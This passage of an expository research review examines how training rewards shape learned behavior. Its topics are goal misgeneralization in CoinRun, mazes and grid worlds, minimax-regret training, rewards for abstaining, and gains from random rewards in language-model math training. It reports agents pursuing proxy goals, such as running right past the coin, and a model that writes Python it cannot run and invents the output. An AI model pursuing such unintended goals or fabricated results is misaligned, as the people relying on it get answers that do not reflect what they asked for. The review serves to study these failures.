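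| Behavior | Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Moved | The new objective pays for it | See whether its share also changes among answers that are alike in other respects |
| Moved | It goes along with something the objective pays for | Train from a starting model in which the two are unrelated, and see whether the shift disappears |
| Moved | The new data also changed what the model could learn | Keep the new data and change only the reward |
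| Stayed | The model inherited it from the starting model | Measure the starting model, then repeat the test from a different one |
| Stayed | The training algorithm favors it | Train with a constant or placebo reward, or with another algorithm |
| Stayed | It is useful under both objectives | Add an objective under which it costs reward |
| Stayed | The model never tried the alternative | Look for the alternative in the training samples, or start from a model that sometimes shows it |
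| Stayed | Selection was too weak | Raise β or N, train longer and add replicate runs |
| Stayed | Direct and indirect selection canceled out | See whether its share changes among answers that are alike in other respects |

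## Game environments in which two goals come apart

CoinRun is a game with a coin at the right-hand end of each level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well an agent (a program that acts in a game) copes with levels it hasn't seen. A generator can produce any number of levels, each with different obstacles. The character starts on the far left and dies if it hits an obstacle. The agent earns a reward only for reaching the coin.

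Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of the game to test which goal an agent learns when two goals earn the same reward. Their agent was a neural network that took the screen as input and controlled the character. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, where the coin gave a reward of 10 and was always at the end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the trained agent with the coin in random reachable places. It still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result was consistent across several random seeds.

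In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but appears to pursue a different goal from the one training rewarded, and so it earns little reward. An agent can also fail in a new environment because its skills break down. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which was rewarded for visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training, it was often accompanied by a bot that visited them in that order. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and kept incurring penalties, even though it could see its own rewards. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random without a guide would. The reward was correct throughout, so goal misgeneralization can happen without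 any mistake in the reward.

### Moving some of the coins during training

Langosco and colleagues ran a separating test by trying the trained CoinRun agent on levels with moved coins. They also ran a retraining test, in which they trained a series of agents on mixtures of levels, with the coin in a random place in some levels and at the end in the rest. For each agent, they measured how often it died or got stuck on ordinary levels, and how often it missed a moved coin but reached the end.

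When the coin was moved in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often, and moving it in more levels reduced misses further. Even a few such levels have a large effect because only they reward the two goals differently.

The agents' behavior therefore tracks the training objective. But Langosco and colleagues don't report training any agents on the same levels with a reward for reaching the end, so moving the coins may have changed the agents' behavior partly by making coins easier to recognize.

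An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the results need a baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Even the worst agent, which had only seen coins at the end of the level, missed fewer coins than this baseline predicts, so by this measure it did not ignore the coin entirely.

Two later experiments suggest that the agent's attraction to the coin is weak at best. Shah and colleagues repeated the study with a different learning algorithm and a network with some memory. They trained ten replicates and tested each on 1,000 episodes. The original kind of agent earned almost the same average reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that it got coins only by bumping into them.

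Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, which is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin, because a program that picked randomly among moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down got 55.50%. With so many levels, the gap is unlikely to be chance. But the trained agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, and Armstrong and colleagues think this could explain the whole gap, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins. They also saw the agent jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

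The comparison by Shah and colleagues seems the cleanest of these, because the same agent plays with and without a visible coin and is equally skilled at surviving in both cases. The disagreement with Langosco and colleagues may come from a difference in algorithm or scoring. Armstrong and colleagues report that one of the earlier study's authors confirmed it had used a different baseline, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

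Shah and colleagues also changed the training levels by spreading the coin over a range of positions that always included the end of the level. They varied how far back the range began. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, usually short of the end but never far from it, went on to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had instead placed the coin anywhere in a few of the training levels, which was also enough to teach agents to collect it.

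### To the right, or to the wall

The coin always lay next to a tall wall, so an agent that ignores the coin might be heading for the wall instead of just going right. To distinguish these two goals, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which suggests that its goal was to move right rather than to reach the wall.

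The same system also learned a second proxy goal. The training method used two networks that shared most of their layers. The actor chose the moves, and the critic predicted future reward, which helped train the actor. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the critic's prediction peaked just before the character reached the wall, where the coin would have been in training. If the actor had followed the critic's predictions, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. A researcher who examined only the critic would therefore have been wrong about what the agent does.

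The wall experiment illustrates the main limit of this design. It can identify which feature the behavior follows only among goals that somebody has thought to separate. Before the wall became permeable, every run to the end was evidence for both explanations. Other explanations have still not been ruled out. For example, the character always starts on the far left, so moving right also takes it away from the start. Starting it in the middle of a level with open ground on both sides could test this, but other explanations will always be possible.

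*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general problem as a lemma that training may produce the wrong goal in such cases. The lemma does not establish how likely this is, which depends on the network and the training algorithm.

It would help to read an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, instead of guessing at it from behavior. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which, unlike large neural networks, a person can read as a series of simple questions about the situation. It uses them to detect goal misgeneralization in a small grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. A person can check the tree to see whether the policy uses the goal's position at all.

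### Mazes, keys and shields

In another game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Agents that trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The experimenters then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that agents relied on the proxy even when it was no longer perfect.

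In CoinRun, spreading the coins over a fifth of the level had been enough. The difference is probably because the mistake loses more reward in CoinRun, where a character that runs past the coin and stays at the wall gets nothing. A mouse that heads for the corner ends up near the cheese anyway and can collect it slightly late, so the reward barely favors going straight to the cheese.

A third game contains keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already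 carrying.

Here the proxy is something useful that the agent kept pursuing after it had stopped being useful. Shah and colleagues studied a similar case and did change the training. In their grid world, an apple earns 1 and a collision with a monster costs 1. A shield earns nothing, but an agent carrying one destroys the next monster that hits it. The experimenters trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten seeds for each length, and tested all of them on 200 steps. (They dropped the best and worst seed for each length.)

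Monsters are almost always around for the first 25 steps. Agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and they ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. All the agents had the same reward rule, so the difference came from which situations they had met. The short episodes did contain some evidence against the proxy, since agents got rewards for apples but never for shields, but it wasn't enough to prevent the habit.

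### Letting an adversary choose the levels

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied, in theory and by experiment, how rare *distinguishing* levels can be in training and still change the goal an agent learns. A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly at the true goal. Most levels with the cheese away from its usual corner are distinguishing. The share of training levels that are distinguishing is α.

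A small α is risky because training may stop while the agent still pursues the proxy. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 on each level, and training stops once its average is within ε of the best possible. An agent that plays perfectly on ordinary levels but pursues the proxy on distinguishing ones loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at this agent. For example, let α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and suppose the agent loses 0.9 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is only 0.009, so training may stop, but its average loss rises to 0.9 if it then meets only distinguishing levels.

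Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short. The *regret* of a policy π on a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the average reward a policy collects on the level, with later rewards discounted. In words, regret is the difference between what the best policy would get and what this one gets. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is as small as possible. It can be pictured as a game in which an adversary picks the levels and the agent tries to leave it no good choice.

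If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every level, and also on any mixture of levels. This guarantee doesn't depend on α, but it assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels and that the reward is still correct on them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified versions of the earlier games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to go to the dish. In the third, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied α from 0.001% to 10% and also tested 0% and 100%.

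Ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, failed in the corner and key games until α reached about 10%. In the dish game, 1% was enough. Below these thresholds, agents had learned to play, since they still did well on ordinary levels, but they pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun isn't enough in every game. Someone who tried only 1% in the corner game would have seen little change in behavior and might have concluded that the reward for cheese didn't matter.

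The adversarial methods keep a store of levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and train on those more often. The simpler method only replays levels that have already come up, while a more advanced one also makes altered copies of them. In the corner game, every adversarial method worked at α = 1%. When the experimenters gave the advanced method the exact best score for each level, it was robust in all three games at every α above zero, even 0.001%.

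In practice nobody knows the best possible score, so the adversary has to estimate it, for example from the highest score the agent has ever achieved on that level. In the key game, this estimate was too low on levels with few chests, because agents seldom got a high score there by luck. The adversary therefore passed over those levels, which were the ones that mattered, and the advanced method did worse than ordinary training.

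At α = 0, there are no distinguishing levels for the adversary to find. It could still prevent the failure if its edits could create such levels, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. So the experimenter doesn't have to name the proxy goal, but someone still has to provide a space of levels in which the proxy can fail.

It also matters that the adversary selects levels for high regret. When it selected levels with the lowest scores instead, in most runs of the corner game it filled about 80% of its store with mazes in which the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. Agents learned almost nothing from these mazes. An impossible maze has a low score but zero regret, because no policy could have done better.

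Two further experiments show that the threshold doesn't depend only on α. Training for longer helped a little. In the dish game, ordinary training at α = 0.1% gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps, but at lower values of α even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most adversarial methods achieved in 200 million. The way the network receives its input also mattered. The main version of the game encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to make the dish easier to learn. With a single copy of each, all the methods were fairly robust even at small α. Repeating the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to fail, though the reward and the mixture of levels stayed the same. When two goals earn nearly equal rewards, how easily the network learns each feature may therefore largely determine which goal it adopts.

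### Choosing between unfamiliar objects

Langosco and colleagues also tested a case where, unlike in CoinRun, neither goal was clearly the intended one. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to get there. The agent had apparently learned to follow color more than shape, although the training reward was consistent with either.

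*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the reverse, so this result does not hold for such networks in general. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. They tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colors or shapes that no agent had seen in training. Shape tended to matter more than color, and crosses had the strongest effect. The two studies used different networks and different pictures, and either could explain the difference in results. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of objects, but the pattern holds across many sequences.

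These agents chose fairly consistently between two objects, even though they had never had to make such a choice before. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted the scores to some of the pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73% of the pairs.

Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values until the object reaches a target value, v. In the simplest version, all features are equally easy to learn and their values start at zero.

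| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | v/2 | v/2 | 0 |
| After further training on a red ring | 3v/4 | v/2 | v/4 |

When the second stage begins, the agent already values a red ring at v/2 because it is red. Training adds the other v/2, split between red and ring, so the agent still values crosses more than rings even though its latest rewards were all for a ring. If the second object had been a black ring, which shares no feature with the first object, the value of ring would have reached v/2. In the real agents, old values also persisted, and a shared feature limited the learning of new ones.

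The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has 57 adjustable parameters for 298 agents, including extra ones trained with a distracting object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the choices of agents with two. The order of the stages mattered, but a version that left out order predicted almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences in agents' choices.

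This is a practical reason to start a retraining test from the starting model. If researchers instead train a finished agent further on a new objective, the test measures the old and new goals together.

### When a direction counts as a goal

An obvious objection to the CoinRun result is that moving right need not be a goal. It could be a habit, like a wind-up toy that goes forward until it hits something. Langosco and colleagues do offer a formal test of the difference, based on two ways of explaining an agent's path τ through an environment:

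p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first, p_agt, assumes that an "agent" with some goal R produced the path. It averages the probability of the path over many possible goals, giving each a prior weight η(R). The second, p_dev, assumes that a "device" following some fixed rule d produced the path, and averages over rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over its paths there.

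The test used a 20 × 20 grid where any accessible square could be the goal. A device could react only to the type of square in front of it. The paths came from simple recipes rather than trained networks. A smaller −log p means a better explanation.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
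| At random until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classified all four correctly, but for a pure direction it might well support the objection. Suppose a character in an empty grid of this size runs ten squares straight to the right-hand edge. One rule in four tells a device to move right when the next square is empty, and any such rule explains the whole run. The agent explanation requires the goal to be that one square at the edge, out of about 400, so the device explanation is roughly 100 times as probable. A CoinRun level is harder because the character has to jump and dodge, but nobody has calculated the two probabilities for the trained CoinRun agents. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible prior weights are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.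 *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they also never formally define "low reward".

Shah and colleagues reply to this kind of objection by defining "goal" loosely. On their definition, a model's behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting if the model performs that task well there, even if it doesn't represent the goal internally or desire it. "Get to the right-hand end" then qualifies, because the agent is good at getting there. Langosco and colleagues also limit their claims, saying that their experiments don't show a network searching for ways to achieve an objective. I find this reply adequate for describing what the agents did, but the same behavior is consistent with many goals, which may lead to different predictions about the next environment.

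Shah and colleagues also require, as Langosco and colleagues do not, that the model be capable of the intended task in the new environment, meaning that it could do the task well after a little more training. Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence of this for CoinRun. Their proprietary method, from a company where two of them work, generated two candidate rewards from unlabeled images of the new levels, and a person picked the right one. After another 100,000 time steps of training on that reward, the agent got 71.70% of the coins, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. The agent probably already had most of the skill it needed, since this extra training was tiny compared with the original 200 million steps.

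The maze is better evidence against the wind-up toy objection than CoinRun is. A mouse on its way to the upper right corner often has to turn left or go down to get around a wall, and the walls are different in every maze. If it only moved in a fixed direction, it would get stuck in the first dead end. The trained agents reached the corner, which is much more like having a destination.

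## Experiments that change only the reward

The coin experiments changed the training levels. Results are easier to interpret when the tasks stay the same and only the reward changes. In some experiments that did this, behavior followed the reward closely. In others, a language model improved at mathematics almost as much with random rewards as with rewards for correct answers.

### Planning ahead or taking one step at a time

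Wu and colleagues, who gave the condition under which intermediate rewards leave the best behavior unchanged, also tested whether trained networks conform to it. Their networks play a guessing game simple enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly. The game hides one of four targets. A player can answer immediately or first call some of six tools, each of which returns a noisy clue at a cost. The prompt gives the odds of each target, the odds of each clue, the costs and the budget, all of which change from game to game. A correct answer earns δ^C, where C is the total cost of the calls and δ is just below 1, such as 0.98. A wrong answer earns nothing.

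The main comparison is with two reference policies. The *planner* considers every sequence of calls and clues that could follow and makes the choice with the highest expected final reward. The *one-step* policy values each tool as if the player had to answer right after using it:

value of a tool = δ^c Σ_y P(y) max_z P(z | y)

Here c is the tool's cost, y ranges over the clues the tool could return, and the maximum is the chance that the player's best guess after seeing y is right. The planner's formula replaces that maximum with the value of playing optimally from then on.

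For example, suppose the targets A, B, C and D are equally likely and the budget is 2. An expensive tool costs 2 and reveals whether the target is A, B or neither, so a player who uses it answers correctly 75% of the time. Two cheap tools cost 1 each. One separates A and B from C and D, and the other separates A and C from B and D. Either alone gives only a 50% chance of a correct answer, so the one-step policy buys the expensive tool and spends its whole budget. The planner buys both cheap tools, which together always identify the target.

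Wu and colleagues trained one group of small networks on the outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. They trained a second group on a one-step reward, which scores each call by how much it raised a measure of confidence, after allowing for cost, and gives the call no credit for later results. A third group received the outcome reward plus intermediate rewards that provably don't change which action is best. They then examined 1,024 positions, chosen in advance, where the planner and the one-step policy choose different actions.

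| Reward in training | Chose the planner's action | Chose the one-step action |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| One-step | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Outcome plus harmless intermediate rewards | 87.9% | 8.8% |

Each figure is an average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, so chance can't explain the difference between the first two rows. The third row is a control, showing that not every change in the reward changes the behavior.

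The networks differed in how they made decisions rather than in how well they read the clues. A simple readout of their internal activations recovered the correct odds of each target about equally well in both groups. But when the researchers raised the number of remaining calls from two to four without changing the evidence, the outcome-trained networks shifted 18.7% of their probability to other actions, close to the planner's 20.4%, while the networks trained on the one-step reward shifted only 2.1%. This separating test supports the result of the retraining test.

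The outcome and one-step rewards differ in several ways, so Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only the credit a call receives for later progress. They made the score equal the chance of answering correctly, then multiplied later scores by a discount γ for each step of delay. The actions that earn the most reward are exactly the one-step policy's at γ = 0 and the planner's at γ = 1. They ran five seeds at each of ten values of γ. The second column below gives the share of the 1,024 positions in which the reward favors the planner's action.

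| γ | Reward favors the planner's action | Networks chose the planner's action | Networks chose the one-step action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.9% | 90.5% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 9.1% | 87.3% |
| 0.50 | 18% | 21.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.70 | 53% | 49.0% | 42.4% |
| 0.85 | 84% | 76.7% | 17.5% |
| 0.90 | 94% | 84.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 87.8% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 87.9% | 8.8% |

The networks switch from mostly one-step behavior to mostly planning between γ = 0.50 and γ = 0.70, the same range in which the reward makes that switch. The last positions in which the reward favors a worse outcome disappear between 0.90 and 0.95, and behavior hardly changes after that. Behavior therefore tracks the reward very closely. The exact value at which those positions disappear depends on which set of positions is checked. In a broader set of 4,096, three remained at γ = 0.98.

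At 0.70 and 0.85, in the middle of the range, the networks were closest overall to a policy that plans two calls ahead, which the table doesn't show. A researcher who compared these networks only with the planner and the one-step policy would probably have described them as a mixture of the two.

Wu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained language model, describing the game in ordinary sentences with made-up names for the tools and targets. They again used five seeds but did not vary γ. They measured the distance between two policies as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. Models trained on the outcome reward were 0.131 from the planner and 0.191 from the one-step policy. For models trained on the one-step reward, the distances were 0.268 and 0.114. The contrast persisted when the researchers reworded the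 prompts, but it was weaker than in the small networks, where outcome-trained models were 0.043 from the planner and 0.182 from the one-step policy.

The paper acknowledges that the tasks are small, that people wrote the scoring rules by hand, and that resembling a policy doesn't prove a network runs the same algorithm internally. The language model also received all the probabilities it needed and could choose only from a fixed list of actions. Most of the networks started from random weights, so they had no existing behaviors for training to strengthen. Tracking should be easiest to see under these conditions, none of which hold for a chat model.

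### Rewarding "I don't know"

Rewards for admitting ignorance are a more practical case. Suppose a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn −1, guessing has an expected reward of 2p − 1. This is higher than −1 for any p above zero, so the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. If "I don't know" earns 0 instead, the model should guess only when p is above one half.

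In *TruthRL* (2025), abstention quickly fell to nearly zero in models trained with the two-valued reward but continued at a meaningful rate in those trained with the three-valued reward. In *KARL* (2026), the two-valued reward also eliminated abstention. It improved accuracy but left the models giving many false answers. Guessing in these models therefore tracks the reward, in the direction that the arithmetic predicts.

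The size of the reward for "I don't know" also matters. If that reward is a, guessing has a higher expected reward when the probability p of a correct answer is above (1 + a)/2. Raising a from −0.5 to 0.5 moves this threshold from 25% to 75%. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), changing this reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and false answers across several models and datasets. Moderate values cut false answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

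But a model doesn't always find the behavior that earns the most reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for an answer that is correct or says it is unsure, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could earn the full reward by abstaining on every question. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained before, instead learned to abstain on 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the hard science questions in GPQA. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

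The formula for the ideal trained model helps explain this. Correct and unsure answers earn the same reward, so training multiplies the probability of both by the same factor and preserves their ratio from the starting model. Suppose that on a hard question 1% of the starting model's answers are correct, 2% are unsure and the rest are wrong. Under strong optimization pressure the wrong answers disappear, and two thirds of the remaining answers are unsure. On an easy question with 80% correct and 1% unsure, only about 1% of the remaining answers are unsure. The model ends up abstaining mainly where it would have been wrong, although abstaining everywhere would have earned the same reward.

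*KARL* reports a failure of the three-valued reward that comes from the training algorithm. The usual algorithm in these experiments is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of answers to each question and gives each answer an "advantage",

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A model that is often wrong early in training can learn to abstain so much that every answer in a group is "I don't know". All of them then earn 0, no answer is better than the average, and learning stops. The model never discovers that it could have answered some of the questions. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives collapses of this kind from theory.

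*TruthRL* and *KARL* report conflicting effects of a fixed three-valued reward, presumably because their starting models, questions or training settings differed. Someone who saw only a collapsed model might conclude that the reward favored abstaining on everything, even though answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining on any question the model could get right more than half the time.

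### Rewards that carry no information

Developers often train models on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with progressively worse ones. For all but one of these rewards, they kept the training problems and other settings the same. Their main starting model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics. It initially solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test, and the table shows how much that score rose.

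| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Answers using code, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right final answer | 29.1 | 47% |
| Majority | The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 | 72% |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 86% |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 | 82% |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 93% |

The exception was the incorrect reward. To create it, Shao and colleagues took the starting model's most common answer to each training problem, kept only the problems where that answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that wrong answer. Training with this reward still produced most of the gain that correct rewards did.

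Other models responded differently. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat with uninformative rewards and gained significantly only with correct ones. Meta's Llama models mostly gained little from uninformative rewards or got worse, so a researcher who tried the coin toss only on Llama would have seen nothing strange. Trying only the correct reward on Qwen would have led a researcher to credit it with the whole 29.1-point gain.

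The last column of the table suggests what the training did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves a problem by writing a Python program, which it can't run, and making up the output. Before training, it did this in 65.0% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. The coin-toss reward gradually raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. With the other rewards, the share reached about 90% within 15 steps. Under the correct reward, it then declined as the model became better at solving problems in words.

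If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, the rise in code use to 95.6% would have lifted overall accuracy to about 59.5%, which accounts for roughly half of the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues also changed the use of code directly. Making the model begin every answer by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. Rewarding answers only for containing the word "python" also improved the Qwen math models, but not the others.

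When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without code, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance. Rewarding incorrect answers still helped as much as before on MATH-500, but less on harder tests. Code use therefore explains only part of the effect. The researchers suggest that training may also have made other useful behaviors more common, such as avoiding repetition.

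Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in several such papers, including this one. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that the starting model's score depended heavily on the prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise it substantially. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from fixing a poor way of answering that a better prompt would also have fixed.

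### Why a coin toss can change a model

In the ideal model of training, rewarding answers by coin toss has no effect. Shao and colleagues left the reason for the gains open in 2025, but their revised paper of February 2026 attributes them to a feature of GRPO called clipping. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. To keep these updates from going too far, clipping stops rewarding an increase in the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) once the new probability exceeds the old one by a factor of, say, 1.2. A token with probability 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase. The random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel on average, but clipping unbalances them in favor of whatever the model was already likely to write.

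Shao and colleagues tested this by switching clipping off or by choosing batch sizes that made it irrelevant. In these runs, random rewards gave no reliable gain over 650 steps, and the use of code didn't rise as it had with clipping. But runs without clipping varied a lot between seeds, and some improved by chance. With clipping on, the researchers also tried rewarding answers at random with probabilities of 0.001, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All four eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the main result.

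Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself make them better. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, another model family, which conflicts with the earlier finding that the effect is mostly limited to Qwen. Their explanation is that the effect depends on the strength of the starting model. Random rewards do harm when they reward a wrong answer or penalize a right one, and a model that is usually right gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

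Another possibility is that Qwen had seen the test. According to a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.60% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. To rule out memorized problems, researchers created RandomCalculation, a set of new arithmetic problems, and found that only correct rewards produced stable gains on it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

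The results of Shao and colleagues on a yearly mathematics competition fit this explanation. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the gains from all the other rewards ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it can't only have been reproducing memorized answers.

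### Random rewards on random text

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on OLMo-2, whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training. They used arithmetic word problems made from templates and set aside 200 for testing, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers, though it had seen similar problems late in pretraining. They took a snapshot from the end of that stage, which scored 20.5%, and trained it for 500 steps with different rewards and different prompt text.

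| Reward and training text | Runs | Best final score | Average final score | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, original problems | 4 | 100% | 99.4% | 4 | 0 |
| Random, original problems | 32 | 78.0% | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Random, unrelated quiz questions with a math instruction | 16 | 86.5% | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Random, random tokens with a math instruction | 32 | 68.5% | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
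| Random, random tokens alone | 32 | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, one run rose from about 20% to 68.5% even though neither the reward nor the question contained any mathematics. The model's instructions were to solve the problem, show its reasoning and put the answer in a certain form. Apparently these instructions were enough to bring out relevant behavior, which the random updates could then strengthen by chance.

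But 68.5% was the best of 32 runs, and the average fell below the starting score. The instruction made the model's score change more, both up and down. Half of the runs with it moved by over 10 points, compared with none of those without it, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in successes, four against none, is not statistically significant (p = 0.125). Random rewards therefore taught this model arithmetic in a few runs, but not reliably.

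The table also shows that OLMo-2's accuracy closely tracks the reward. On the original problems, replacing coin-toss rewards with correct ones raised the average final score from 14.0% to 99.4%.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 snapshots on the same answers with the same coin tosses, this time without clipping. One snapshot came from just before the final stage of pretraining and the other from early in that stage. They trained each snapshot in 16 runs on answers written by the earlier snapshot and 16 on answers written by the later one. Training on the earlier snapshot's answers raised the earlier snapshot's score by an average of 0.6 points and the later one's by 4.5. Training on the later snapshot's answers raised them by 2.9 and 13.7 points. In one run, the later snapshot went from 13.5% to 80.0%.

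Clipping can't have caused these gains. Both models trained on the same wrong answers that the coin rewarded, so the number of those answers can't explain the difference between the models. This counts against a simple version of the model-strength explanation, although strength could still matter when a model learns from its own answers. The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the averages. Only one of six comparisons planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it measured the size of the change in either direction, not improvement.

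Another problem is that some models answered the question and then invented a new one, and the scorer sometimes took a number from the invented part. When the researchers scored only the text before the invented question, the earlier model's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, and the model got worse on average during training. The later model still improved. Some of the apparent gain in arithmetic in these experiments may therefore be a change in how a model presents or ends its answers.

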